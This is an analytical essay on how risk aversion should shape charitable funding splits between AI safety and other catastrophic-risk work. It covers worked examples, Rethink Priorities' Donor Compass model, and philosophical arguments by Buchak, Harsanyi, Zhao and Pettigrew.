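In the two-timeline example, a donor who risk-weights the difference they make gives $38.5 million to AI-focused work whenever p is between 0.168 and 0.555, so evidence that keeps p in that range doesn't change the split. At p = 0.56 they give AI-focused work the whole $100 million, and by then the all-AI budget is about 20 points ahead in expected value. A donor who maximises expected value makes a single, larger move of $100 million at p = 0.308, where the budgets before and after the move have equal expected value.

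A fixed share keeps some disagreements about timelines, but not all, from affecting the budget. Two donors with timeline probabilities of 0.25 and 0.50 can share a budget, while two at 0.54 and 0.57 disagree about where $61.5 million should go.

Ambiguity can make a funder ignore news even away from the kink. Condie, Ganguli and Illeditsch (2015), in *Information Inertia*, model maxmin investors who don't know how well a signal predicts a stock's returns. When the signal is somewhat worse than expected, an investor worries that returns will be lower if the signal is a good predictor, and that more of the risk remains if it is a poor one. Over a range of bad signals, these worries offset each other and the investor doesn't respond. In one of their calibrations, this happens with 16% of the signals that are worse than expected. A funder unsure how far to trust a forecaster could ignore disappointing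 forecasts for a similar reason. Under the smooth model of ambiguity, Condie and colleagues find that investors always respond, though only slightly if they are very averse to ambiguity.

Whether shares stay fixed also depends on when the funder decides. Billot and colleagues report a 2019 result by Greinecker and Kuzmics that ambiguity-averse investors act just like expected-utility maximisers if they have to say in advance how much they would buy at each price. This is because an order that depends on an uncertain price is itself a hedge. The funder in the section on ambiguity aversion that planned its response to a free evaluation was in much the same position, and its best plan moved two thirds of the budget. A maxmin funder that wants a fixed share has to decide after each forecast arrives and give up the benefit of planning.

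### Other donors' money

The 38.5% share also depends on whether the donor is risk-averse about the difference their own money makes or the difference all donors make together. Suppose other donors control 90 units of funding and put 70% of it into AI-focused work, and a new donor has ten units.

| New donor's choice | Own points, short | Own points, long | Everyone's points, short | Everyone's points, long |
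|---|---|---|---|---|
| All other work | 10 | 60 | 667 | 348 |
| 38.5% AI-focused | 44.6 | 44.6 | 702 | 333 |
| All AI-focused | 100 | 20 | 757 | 308 |

If the donor risk-weights only their own points, they give 38.5% to AI-focused work for any p between 0.168 and 0.555. If they risk-weight everyone's points, long timelines are the worse case whatever they do, so they give all ten units to other work until p reaches 0.555, like an investor who uses new money to hedge a large existing holding. Maximin applied to everyone's points would give everything to other work at any p. Minimax regret gives 69% to AI-focused work in both cases.

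A new donor of this size could balance the combined total only if the others gave between about 32% and 43% to AI-focused work. If the others gave 40%, the new donor would give a quarter of their own money to it. Outside that range, the new donor would put all their money into one kind of work, so a donor who hedges the combined total usually has no fixed share.

Actual giving is well outside that range. About 87% of Coefficient Giving's AI and biosecurity money goes to AI, according to its figures for 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another large funder in the field, gave about $29 million to AI and $2.5 million to biosecurity in 2025, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. With the payoffs in the worked example, other catastrophic-risk work would need roughly another $1.45 billion to balance Coefficient Giving's AI grants alone. A small donor who hedges the combined total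 can therefore give everything to other work without overshooting.

That donor's budget would also depend heavily on one organisation, Coefficient Giving. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates that Coefficient Giving gave $409 million in 2025 and the next largest funder $60 million, and it expects $1 billion and $250 million in 2026. The gap now looks smaller than in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, which puts Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety at ten or more times that of almost any other funder. Still, a change of policy at Coefficient Giving could alter the balance more than all the small donors together.

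### Giving alone and giving together

Buchak distinguishes two ways to think about charitable giving. If giving is an individual enterprise, each donor treats what everyone else gives as part of the background. If it is a collective enterprise, the background includes only what would happen if none of the donors gave, and the question is what they should do with their combined money.

In the example, the collective answer is to put 38.5% of all 100 units into AI-focused work, which would achieve 446 points under either timeline. But the other donors are not following this plan. The new donor could still apply the collective view in two ways. They could give 38.5% of their own money to AI-focused work, as everyone in the group should, or they could give everything to other work to bring the total closer to the plan. The second seems better for someone who cares about results, since giving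 38.5% when nobody else does leaves the group badly exposed to long timelines.

It is also unclear who belongs to the group. Governments spend far more than philanthropists on public health and arms control. If their spending counts, the AI share of the total may already be below 38.5%, and a donor hedging that total might have to give everything to AI-focused work instead. If the aim is to protect people from catastrophes, it is hard to see why a donor would count foundations but not health ministries.

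Donors who hedge the difference their own giving makes avoid these questions, because they don't need to know anything about anyone else's budget. But this approach has the drawback that Greaves and colleagues identified in the case of Rio and Renzo, where two cautious donors together did worse than two bold ones.

### Budgets that funders protect for other reasons

A foundation may keep a budget steady for reasons other than risk aversion. Before it became Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy planned to divide its capital into buckets and run each according to a different worldview, such as one that gives great weight to the long-term future or to animals. One argument for this was that it is fair, because people with different values would have agreed to share their money before they knew which of them would end up rich. Good Ventures' *Dividing Our Money Between Causes* compares this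 to friends who buy lottery tickets and agree to split any winnings.

The current version, in Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, rests mainly on the idea that some moral views can't be compared on a single scale. The organisation generally divides money between worldviews by how credible it finds each one. It rejects simple hedging as a reason to split the money, because a philanthropist can't go bankrupt as an investor can, and so can aim for the greatest expected impact.

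This doesn't settle the division between AI and pandemics, because both belong to the global catastrophic risk worldview. Within a worldview, Coefficient Giving has usually used a different rule. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes a long-standing effort to make the last dollar do about as much good in each area, within causes and sometimes across them. That is expected value with diminishing returns, the second row of the table at the start of this section, and under it the budget should change whenever p changes.

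A funder may also keep a programme open for organisational reasons. Coefficient Giving says that working in several areas lets it expand quickly in response to new evidence, helps teams learn from each other and attracts staff with different views. A funder persuaded by this might give each kind of work at least 15% of the budget and otherwise maximise expected value. In the worked example, it would give AI-focused work 15% when p was below 0.308 and 85% when p was above. The share is constant within each range and both kinds of work receive money, so this budget meets the definition of a fixed share even though the funder is not risk-averse.

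An outsider could tell such a minimum from a hedge by asking what the funder would do if the payoffs changed. If AI-focused work turned out to be twice as effective under short timelines, a donor hedging the difference they make would cut its share from 38% to 22%. The 15% minimum would not change, and neither would a bucket whose size depended only on how credible the funder found a worldview.

Donor size also matters for practical reasons. Coefficient Giving thinks it can make sense for smaller donors to focus on one area, and someone giving $1,000 has no staff to retain or programmes to keep open. But a donor of any size can split their giving to hedge against uncertainty about the difference it makes.

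## What risk-adjusted models of actual funds recommend

The shares calculated so far use invented payoffs. Rethink Priorities has twice applied risk-averse rules to estimates for real charities, first in a 2023 study and then in a model it has used since May 2026 to give away money. In both, risk aversion about the difference a donor makes mostly moved money out of existential-risk work and did little to balance funding between existential risks.

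### The 2023 study

Laura Duffy's study for Rethink Priorities compared existential-risk projects with malaria nets, road safety laws, cage-free campaigns for hens and two ways of helping farmed shrimp. She modelled caution about how the world turns out by applying Buchak's rule to eight states of the world, defined by whether hens are suffering, whether shrimp are suffering and whether a catastrophe destroys the value of the future. She modelled caution about how much difference the donor makes with two rules, a version of Buchak's and weighted linear utility, and counted an existential-risk project as a success only if it prevented a catastrophe. In another model she counted any reduction in risk as a success, but gave extra weight to the lowest estimates of that reduction.

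The existential-risk projects were hypothetical. The "risky" project had a higher expected value than the "conservative" one, but was less likely to have any effect and more likely to backfire. Duffy modeled each project twice, once with benefits lasting 100 to 1,000 years and once with benefits lasting 10,000 to 100,000 years.

The table gives some of her results in orders of magnitude. A score of 3 means at least 1,000 units of value per $1,000 spent, and −3 means a loss of more than 1,000. The units differ between columns, so scores are comparable only within a column.

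| Project | Expected value | Buchak's rule, difference made | Reductions in risk count, strong ambiguity aversion | Buchak's rule, whole world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky, longer benefits | 5 | −5 | −5 | 4 |
| Conservative, longer benefits | 4 | −3 | 4 | 3 |
| Risky, shorter benefits | 3 | −3 | −3 | 2 |
| Conservative, shorter benefits | 2 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Cage-free campaigns | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
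| Malaria nets | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Even slight caution about whether one's own money would prevent a catastrophe made the risky project worse than doing nothing. The conservative project still beat doing nothing under slight caution, but not under the moderate caution shown in the second column. Duffy illustrates the cutoff with a choice between saving 10 people for certain and a chance of saving 1,000. Someone who maximises expected value takes the gamble if the chance is above 1%. Under Buchak's rule, a donor who needs at least a 3% chance to take it would fund none of the existential-risk projects.

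That is mild caution compared with the worked example. If r is a power of p, a 3% cutoff corresponds to roughly r(p) = p^1.3, whereas a donor with r(p) = p² would need a 10% chance. So the donor who holds AI-focused work at 38.5% is too cautious for any of Duffy's existential-risk projects, unless they count a lower chance of catastrophe as an achievement in itself. If they do, the conservative project keeps its full score even under strong ambiguity aversion, and reliability becomes the main thing to look for.

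A companion study by Rethink Priorities describes twelve ways that spending $100 million on existential risk might turn out, counting only benefits to people over the next 120 to 180 years. Two of the scenarios differ only in the chance of harm, which isolates its effect. Both projects have a 90% chance of changing the level of risk, but the change is for the better 90% of the time in one and only 55% of the time in the other. The overall chance of making things worse is therefore 9% for the first and about 40% for the second.

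On average, the first project gains 188 years of healthy life per $1,000 and the second gains 88, compared with 19 for malaria nets. But if a funder is even slightly averse to making no difference or doing harm, the second project is worse than doing nothing. The first is still better than doing nothing if that aversion is small to moderate.

Neither study assigns these profiles to AI or to pandemics. A portfolio in either field can contain both risky and safer projects, so "risky" does not stand for AI safety. Pandemic funding, for example, can support research on dangerous pathogens, which could start a pandemic, or mask stockpiles, which are very unlikely to. Both studies also assume that returns don't diminish, so a funder can use them to rank projects but not to decide how to divide a budget.

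### The Cross-Cause Fund and Donor Compass

In May 2026 Rethink Priorities launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which pools donations and divides them among eight funds in global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risk. The three most relevant here are Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity, and Longview Philanthropy's funds for nuclear weapons policy and AI safety. Donors can use the Donor Compass to run the same model on their own assumptions. Webster reports in *Cross-Cause Fund* that the first round of grants totaled more than $700,000.

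In the model's first stage, as Rethink Priorities described it at launch, the team simulated each fund's effects and summarised them in a grid of six time periods by eight risk profiles. The periods run from the first five years to everything after year 500. The risk profiles include plain expected value, several strengths of weighted linear utility, and profiles that discount the best outcomes, magnify harms or do both.

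The model then scores every fund under 14 worldviews. A worldview is a set of answers about how much different beings matter, how much each time period counts, which risk profile to use and how far AI might undermine other work. The team gives each worldview a credence, or degree of belief. The model then uses nine methods to turn the 14 sets of scores into budgets, one per method. It allocates $2 million at a time and lowers a fund's score as the fund receives money. The final recommendation is the average of the nine budgets, weighted by the team's confidence in each method.

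Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* rejects the idea of publishing one ideal split between causes, because diminishing returns make the best split depend on the size of the budget. The team treats its donors as parts of one very large donor and calculates the split for $200 million. Because the first round is so small, this approach makes sense only if many other donors follow the same advice.

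### The published example

The clearest view of how risk attitudes change the results comes from Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works*, which uses data from March 2026. It starts with a donor who cares only about humans, gives some weight to every time period and applies no discount for AI. For each type of effect, a fund scores

moral weight × the sum over periods of (value in the period × weight on the period)

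GiveWell's grants, for example, score 11,706 for lives saved in the first five years and about 12,900 once later years are included. Reduced disability and higher incomes bring the total to 20,024. The catastrophic-risk funds' scores reach 10³¹ because preventing extinction would allow something like 10³² years of human life after year 500, which the donor counts at a tenth of their value.

| Fund | Expected value | "Upside skeptical" profile |
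|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
| Nuclear | 1.11 × 10³¹ | −5.21 × 10²⁹ |
| AI | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |

If the donor maximises expected value, the first $10 million goes to biosecurity. With $100 million, diminishing returns lead to a split of $60 million for biosecurity and $40 million for nuclear work. AI safety receives nothing in either case, because its score is a tenth of the other two.

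These scores assume that existential risk is unusually high now and will fall if humanity gets through the present period. Duffy, who explained this in the comments on the launch, called it a weakness because risk might stay level or rise again later. She also confirmed that the scores depend heavily on whether a donor gives the far future zero weight or a small positive weight. In the example, the weight on the years after 500 would have to fall from 0.1 to about 10⁻²⁸ before the value they add to the biosecurity fund dropped to GiveWell's level. Five of the 14 worldviews, with 30% of the credence, avoid this problem because they give no weight to anything more than 100 years away.

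### Why possible harm decides the result

The "upside skeptical" profile is for donors who distrust the most optimistic simulations. It gives full weight to a fund's outcomes up to the 97.5th percentile. Between there and the 99.9th percentile, an outcome at percentile q gets a weight of

e^(−(ln 100 / 1.5) × (q − 97.5))

The model gives outcomes a weight of 10% at the 98.25th percentile, 1% at the 99th, and zero above the 99.9th. It then divides by the average weight, about 0.98.

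Discounting good outcomes cannot by itself make a score negative. A grant with a 2% chance of achieving 1,000 points, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of 20 and an upside-skeptical score of about 0.7, which is still better than keeping the money. If the grant also has a 5% chance of doing 100 points of harm, its expected value is still positive, at 15, but its upside-skeptical score drops to about −4.4 because the profile removes most of the possible gain and counts the possible harm in full.

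The same thing happens to all three catastrophic-risk funds, and the whole $10 million goes to GiveWell. Rethink Priorities attributes this to the model treating the most likely outcome as slightly harmful. But scores can be negative even when by far the most likely outcome is no effect, as in the example just given.

We can use the two columns of scores to estimate how close each fund's gains and losses are. For the AI fund, the outcomes that keep their weight add up to a net loss of roughly 2.65 × 10³¹. The fund's expected value is 1.10 × 10³⁰, so the gains that the profile removes must be about 2.76 × 10³¹, only about 4% more than the losses. If the AI fund's best results were 5% less valuable, even a donor who maximises expected value would do better to keep the money. For the biosecurity fund, the gains are about 23 times the losses.

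The low score for AI safety therefore comes mainly from the team's estimate of how often this work backfires. Someone who thinks AI grants rarely do harm, such as by speeding up dangerous research, could accept the rest of the model and reach a very different ranking. The published example doesn't include this case.

The cutoff also affects the results. If a fund's successes make up the best 1% of its simulations, the profile removes nearly all of their value, but if they make up the best 5%, it leaves more than half. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* describes the cutoff as a judgement call and says that a different one would have produced different results.

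This profile heavily discounts long shots but is almost risk-neutral at ordinary odds. In the worked example, it behaves like Buchak's rule with r(p) slightly below p, and keeps the 38.5% split only while p is between about 0.30 and 0.32. A donor could use it to justify no longer funding existential-risk work at all, but it would give them almost no protection against changes in AI forecasts.

### How combining worldviews creates shares

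Most of the splitting in the model comes from disagreement between worldviews. Suppose a donor gives 80% credence to the upside-skeptical view in the example and 20% to maximising expected value. Under *credence-weighted aggregation*, the donor allocates a share of the money according to each view, equal to its credence. With $10 million, GiveWell gets $8 million and biosecurity gets $2 million.

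Another method is to *maximise expected choiceworthiness*, which means backing the fund with the highest average score across the views. This gives biosecurity the whole $10 million. Its average is 0.2 × 1.12 × 10³¹ minus 0.8 × 5.18 × 10²⁹, or about 1.8 × 10³⁰, far higher than any health charity's. Biosecurity's average would stay positive as long as the donor gave at least 4.4% credence to maximising expected value, while the AI fund would need about 96%.

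So two donors with the same beliefs, the same doubts about risk and the same data can disagree about 80% of the budget because of a choice that few people have considered. Rethink Priorities' *We should be more uncertain about cause prioritization* argues more generally that these methods give very different results even when the beliefs and facts are the same. Averaging the results of nine methods makes the recommendation less dependent on any one of them, but the weights on the methods are also judgements.

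Diminishing returns cause more splitting when the budget is larger. If the donor has $100 million and puts 70% credence on maximising expected value, credence weighting gives $40 million to biosecurity, $30 million to nuclear work, $30 million to GiveWell and, again, nothing to AI safety.

Credence weighting can produce a fixed share without any aversion to risk. In the worked example, AI-focused work does best when p is above 0.308. Suppose a funder gives 60% credence to forecasters who put p at 0.2 and 40% to others who put it at 0.5, and spends each group's share of the money on whatever does best on that group's forecast. AI-focused work then gets 40%, and would still get 40% if the forecasts rose to 0.3 and 0.9. It would get everything if the first group's forecast rose above 0.308, or if the funder averaged the original forecasts, because the average is 0.32. The 40% share is therefore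 stable under small changes in the forecasts, but it changes with the funder's credence in each group.

### How AI timelines enter the model

At launch, the model had no distribution over when transformative AI would arrive. Instead, each worldview could apply an AI discount, a percentage cut in the score of every fund that doesn't work on AI risk. Marcus Davis, who leads Rethink Priorities, explained that the 40% default was meant to cover both the chance of an AI catastrophe and the chance that AI would make other work less effective or pointless. He arrived at the figure by combining his own judgement with the views of several people in cause prioritisation and AI, including some at AI companies. He called it an approximation with no rigorous model behind it.

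In the worked example, a 40% discount on other catastrophic-risk work, relative to what that work achieves if timelines are long, corresponds to a p of 0.48. Davis chose the 40% figure before the November forecasts, so a higher discount may now be justified. But he also reported that raising the discount to 90% moves little extra money to AI safety and reduces the total for catastrophic risks.

In the published scores, biosecurity's expected value is about ten times AI's, so a 40% discount still leaves it six times as high. AI starts to receive a share of a large budget only when the discount reaches about 90%, which makes the two scores equal. Under the upside-skeptical profile, no discount below 100% helps AI, because GiveWell's score shrinks but stays above zero while the AI fund's score stays negative. Davis made the more general point that making everything else less effective doesn't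 give donors the risk attitude they need to back long shots.

He thought the total for catastrophic risks probably fell because the discount also applies to biosecurity and nuclear work. That can't be the whole explanation, because health and animal funds take the same percentage cut. He also mentioned interactions with diminishing returns and with the methods of combining worldviews, which probably account for the rest.

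Readers objected to the discount for several reasons. One doubted that 46% of the money should go to animal welfare, as the model then recommended, when AI might soon transform the world and make current charities irrelevant. Davis answered that these charities can adapt, and that AI might make some of their work cheaper. The reader replied that organisations are often slow to change, and suspected that people working on biosecurity could move to new problems more easily than people working on animal welfare.

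Davis partly agreed about biosecurity. Because biological defences also protect against some AI disasters, he expected future versions to give biosecurity and nuclear work their own discounts.

Another reader, commenting on Rethink Priorities' announcement, found the Donor Compass question about AI baffling. The reader thought someone skimming might take 0% to mean that AI risk doesn't matter, when it means no adjustment to other causes, and couldn't tell what 20% or 50% would mean. The reader also wondered why anyone should adjust further in favour of AI when the model ought to account for it already. A donor who raises the discount because they think AI safety is important risks counting that importance twice, since the AI fund's score already includes it.

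### What the later version changes

According to the team's methodology, the current model replaces the single discount with a separate multiplier for each fund. A multiplier below 1 means AI will make the fund less effective, and one above 1 means more effective. The model separately accounts for the chance that extinction cuts a fund's work short. The multipliers go further than the separate discounts Davis had in mind, because they allow for the possibility that AI makes biosecurity work more effective.

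The team has also reduced the number of aggregation methods from nine to six, and separated distrust of extreme estimates from aversion to risk. Donors can now discount long-run effects either because those effects may fade or because nobody can tell whether they are good or bad. On the homepage of Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund*, the team says it has less confidence in the split among the catastrophic-risk funds than in its other splits, because it depends on very uncertain estimates of how dangerous each risk is. This split is the part of the recommendation that matters to a funder choosing between AI safety and biosecurity.

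The team promised a detailed sensitivity analysis in May, which Rethink Priorities still lists as in preparation. Neither the 2023 studies nor the published results of the 2026 model vary AI timelines and risk attitudes together to show how funding should shift between AI and other catastrophic risks. The published example varies the risk profile while keeping the AI discount at zero, and Davis's test used the same mix of risk attitudes for every discount.

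Multipliers alone wouldn't fill this gap. At p = 0.5 in the worked example, spending the whole budget on other catastrophic-risk work achieves 10 points if timelines are short and 60 if they are long, an average of 35. Multiplying the 60 by 0.58 gives the same average. But with r(p) = p², a sure 35 points is worth 35, while an even chance of 10 or 60 is worth only 22.5. If a model replaces each timeline gamble with its average, a donor who is cautious about the difference they make seems to be choosing between a sure 35 points and a sure 60 from AI-focused work. They would give everything to AI-focused work, although the same donor chooses the 38.5% split when the model keeps the two timelines separate.

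Davis seems to have had something similar in mind. He thought that getting the discount exactly right mattered less than distinguishing whether AI would make a fund less effective or less likely to have any effect, and working out when each would happen. A model built that way could give each fund a separate result for each AI arrival date, then apply the risk profile.

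## Whether altruists should be risk-averse on behalf of others

Donor Compass lets donors choose their own risk profiles, much as investors do. But investors bear their own losses, while work on existential risk mostly affects strangers, many of whom do not exist yet. Some philosophers think donors should therefore set their own caution aside and maximise the expected good. Others think acting for strangers calls for more caution than acting for oneself.

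### The sure-thing principle

One argument against Buchak's rule starts from Savage's sure-thing principle, under which a state where two options give the same result should not affect the choice between them. Suppose a draw from 100 numbered tickets decides how many lives each of four programmes saves.

| | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Tickets 3–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Risky 1 | 100 | 0 | 10 |
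| Safe 2 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Risky 2 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

A donor with r(p) = p² prefers Safe 1 to Risky 1 (10 to 9.81) but prefers Risky 2 to Safe 2 (0.010 to 0.004). The two choices differ only on tickets 3 to 100, where both programmes in each pair save equal numbers. The sure-thing principle therefore implies that the donor should choose the safe programme both times or the risky one both times. This example is a version of the Allais paradox, and many people make the same choices as this donor.

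Buchak replies that people can reasonably care about a gamble as a whole. Tickets 3 to 100 matter in the first choice because they help make Safe 1 a guarantee, and a guarantee depends on all the tickets together. This reply is more convincing when the donor's own prospects are at stake than when other people's are. If ticket 2 comes up, the ten people whom Risky 1 fails to save lose just as much whether or not ticket 50 would have saved ten others.

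Like the other axioms of expected utility, the principle allows a donor to be risk-averse about the number of lives saved. For example, a donor who maximises the expected square root of lives saved never violates it. Ruling out this kind of risk aversion requires a further premise about the people whose lives are at stake.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi, the critic of maximin, supplied such a premise in 1955. His theorem has three assumptions:

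- each person's prospects are ranked by that person's expected utility;
- the moral ranking of options also satisfies the axioms of expected utility;
- if an option improves the prospects of everyone it affects, it is better overall.

The usual version of the theorem implies that the moral value of an outcome is a weighted sum of people's utilities. If everyone counts equally, the weights are equal, and the best option has the highest expected total utility.

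Zhao's *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* gives an example of what the third assumption rules out. An avalanche has trapped ten hikers. One rescue plan has an even chance of saving all ten and otherwise saves nobody, while another is certain to save four. If each hiker is equally likely to be among the four, the first plan gives everyone a 50% chance of survival and the second gives everyone 40%. A rescuer who uses Buchak's rule with r(p) = p² values the first plan at only 2.5 lives and therefore chooses the second, even though it gives every hiker a lower chance of survival. A rescuer who maximises the expected square root of lives saved makes the same choice.

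The theorem allows people to be cautious about their own lives. If someone would give up a chance of living to 100 to be surer of reaching 70, their utilities already reflect that preference. The theorem excludes any further caution that the donor applies after adding up everyone's utilities.

Someone could reject the third assumption because they think it is worse for a whole community to die together than for the same number of people to die separately. Many people react to extinction this way, but much of that reaction comes from the loss of everyone who would have lived later, which a donor can count in full without being risk-averse. A harder problem is that the theorem applies most directly to a fixed group of people, while humanity's survival determines who will ever exist. Extending the theorem to people who may never be born requires further assumptions.

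Snowden distinguishes choosing for oneself from choosing for others, and thinks that people choosing between gambles with others' welfare should maximise expected welfare rather than be risk-averse. The avalanche example shows the appeal of this view, since the rescuer's caution worsens every hiker's prospects but not the rescuer's own. But many people expect a trustee to take fewer risks with a client's money than with their own, so the distinction doesn't by itself rule out risk aversion on behalf of others. Buchak's view of choosing for others is closer to this expectation.

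### Averaging over many bets

Zhao allows that people may be risk-averse but thinks they should nearly always act as if they were not. Suppose a health official would rather save 400 people for certain than take an even chance of saving 1,000. If the official faced 100 independent choices of this kind, always gambling would have a 97.2% chance of saving more people than always playing safe. So even a fairly cautious official would want to gamble every time.

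Zhao's next premise is that people should make each choice by following the policy that is best for the whole series. Someone who considers each decision in isolation and always chooses the safe option ends up with a series of results that they would have rejected at the start. The series can be one person's decisions over a lifetime or the decisions that everyone faces. The choices needn't be similar, but their results must be independent, and no single decision's stakes can far outweigh those of the others.

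Bets on AI timelines don't meet the first of these conditions. In the worked example with p at 0.5 and r(p) = p², putting everything into AI-focused work is worth 40 points to a donor who is cautious about the difference they make, and the balanced split is worth 44.6. If the donor faced two such choices with independent timelines, always backing AI-focused work would be worth 45 points per choice, and with a hundred choices it would be nearly 58. But AI has only one arrival date, so the donor's AI grants all do well or badly together, and the value per $100 million stays at 40 however many grants they make.

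Zhao illustrates the same problem with a simpler bet, which pays $200 on heads and costs $100 on tails. Almost anyone would find a hundred separate tosses attractive. But if one toss settles all hundred bets, the bettor either gains $20,000 or loses $10,000, and a person who refused the single bet will refuse this too.

Some of the risk in a grant averages out across a large portfolio. A research team may split up, or a vaccine may fail in trials, for reasons unconnected with other grants. A funder with many grants therefore has good reason to be risk-neutral about individual projects, even if it is risk-averse about timelines.

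Zhao also concedes that the argument does not apply to people who have few decisions left. A funder that expects transformative AI within three years may be one of them, and may also think that this decision matters far more than the rest.

### Buchak on choosing for others

Buchak thinks we should be more cautious for other people than we need to be for ourselves. Mogensen (2024) explains her argument in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*. Reasonable people differ in how much risk they accept, and Buchak thinks nobody should impose their own attitude on someone else. On her view, we should follow the other person's attitude if we know it, and otherwise choose as the most cautious reasonable person would, so that nobody can complain that we gambled with their interests. Since we don't know the attitudes of future people, decisions that mainly affect them should be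 very cautious.

Buchak suggests that caring five times as much about the worse half of the possible results as about the better half is close to the reasonable limit. This weighting corresponds to roughly r(p) = p^2.6. If a small donor in the worked example is this cautious about the world, the threshold for AI-focused work moves to 0.13 if the short-timeline world is worse and to 0.63 if the long-timeline world is worse.

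Her principle is about the risks that people face, not a donor's record of success. It therefore supports caution about how the world turns out. A small donor who is cautious in this way puts everything into one kind of work, so defending the 38.5% split requires a different argument.

The principle gives more weight to complaints about too much risk than to complaints about too little. Buchak argues that when you buy ice cream for an acquaintance, the fact that most people like chocolate is a good enough reason to choose it, but if most people would accept a risk and a sizeable minority would not, that isn't a good enough reason to take the risk for someone else. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (Kowalczyk and Venkatesh, 2024) says the asymmetry needs a better defence. One could instead average all the reasonable attitudes, or call one option better only when every reasonable attitude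 favours it.

### The veil of ignorance

Buchak has also applied her principle behind a veil of ignorance, where people choose between societies without knowing who they will be. Someone with an equal chance of being anyone, and with r(p) = p², would value a society of two people with welfare levels of 0 and 10 at only 2.5, so they would prefer one where both people have 4. In this way, risk aversion about one's own place becomes a reason to give extra weight to the worst-off.

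The philosopher Jacob Nebel objected that the veil can go against the wishes of everyone affected. We can show this by adapting the ticket example, with the numbers now standing for welfare. One policy gives Ann Safe 1 and Bob Risky 2, and the other gives Ann Risky 1 and Bob Safe 2. With r(p) = p², both people prefer the first policy.

Yet on every ticket, the two policies lead to the same pair of welfare levels, though Ann and Bob sometimes swap levels. On ticket 1, for instance, one person has 10 and the other has 100 under either policy. Someone behind the veil, who might be Ann or Bob, faces the same gamble under both policies. If the second policy were slightly better in every state, that person would choose it, even if Ann and Bob both still preferred the first.

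The alternative is to follow Ann and Bob's preferences. But then a policymaker would have a reason to make a third person pay for the first policy, even though it produces no better pattern of welfare whichever ticket comes up. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh find that hard to justify to the third person. They think the most promising response is to deny that people's preferences about risk reflect their best interests. A donor would then have less reason to adopt those preferences on people's behalf, unless the donor is their elected or legal representative.

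### Pettigrew on extinction

Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, asks what follows from combining risk aversion with the common view that the value of the future depends on the total happiness in it. Work that prevents extinction raises the chance of a wonderful future, but also of a long and miserable one, for example under a small oligarchy that enslaves everyone else.

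His model has four futures. The values are in years of extremely happy life, and the last column shows the weight each future gets when r(p) = p^1.5.

| Future | Value | Probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | about 99% | about 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | about 1.5% |
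| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 7 million |

Buchak's rule gives the miserable future nearly five times as much weight as the happy one, even though the happy one is a hundred times as likely.

Suppose a donation lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000 and raises the other three probabilities in proportion. It adds about a billion happy years in expected value. With r(p) = p^1.5, however, its value is about −9 million, while a donation that made a painless extinction more likely by the same amount would be worth about +9 million. On these numbers, the preference reverses at roughly r(p) = p^1.4. That is moderate caution, since a person with r(p) = p^1.5 would take 72 of something for certain over an 80% chance of 100. The worked example's r(p) = p² is more cautious.

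Pettigrew builds two arguments on this result. In the first, consequentialism tells people which outcomes are best, and their own attitude to risk rightly determines how they pursue those outcomes. It follows that a moderately cautious person who accepts the model should favour extinction. In the second, everyone should use an attitude to risk that combines the attitudes of everyone affected, with extra weight for the cautious. Since most people are risk-averse, the combined attitude would probably be cautious, and the conclusion would apply even to donors who are not cautious themselves.

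Pettigrew would give cautious attitudes more weight than the evidence alone suggests, without letting them always decide. He supports the extra weight with a case about eight roped hikers. The leader must decide whether to go on towards the summit, at the risk of serious injury to everyone, and can't consult the others. Five would go on and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back. But he thinks Buchak's default is too strong, because it would forbid a risk that had only a one-in-a-million chance of being unwelcome to the person affected.

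The reversal holds for any initial probability of extinction if r(p) is p^1.5 or more cautious. It is more sensitive to the value of the futures. If art, science and other achievements made the long happy future more than about 2.5 times as valuable, a donor with r(p) = p^1.5 would again prefer to prevent extinction. The reversal also depends on how much donations can improve the future as well as prolong it. With r(p) = p^1.7, the donor still favours extinction if both kinds of donation also make the happy future up to nearly ten times more likely relative to the miserable one.

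Pettigrew doesn't recommend acting on any of this. He says he doesn't know what conclusion to draw, and hopes the argument will make people think harder about the role of risk in moral decisions. Many readers will take the argument as evidence against one of its premises, such as the risk-averse rule or the view that only total happiness matters.

Prolonging humanity's existence can also look like a bad bet to people who are neutral about risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* mentions the view that we have a duty not to create bad lives but no duty to create good ones. If that view is right, the chance of a miserable future counts fully against prolonging humanity's existence, while the chance of a happy one adds nothing in its favor.

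### Better ways to avoid a miserable future

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh argue that even a very cautious person should not try to hasten extinction. To make a long, miserable future less likely, it is better to work on its causes, such as permanent totalitarianism or factory farming, because that shifts probability to better futures instead of to extinction.

With Pettigrew's numbers, raising the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000 lowers the probability of the miserable future by only about one in a trillion. If r(p) = p^1.5, a programme that achieved the same reduction by turning miserable futures into mediocre ones would be worth about 15 million happy years, compared with 9 million for raising the probability of extinction. Such a programme is better than raising the probability of extinction for a donor with any attitude to risk, if it can achieve an equal reduction.

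They also doubt that anyone could bring about the painless, voluntary extinction in the model. Realistic means, such as war, engineered pathogens, runaway climate change and reckless AI development, could all leave survivors in a much worse world. Attempting extinction might therefore raise the probability of the future that the cautious person most fears.

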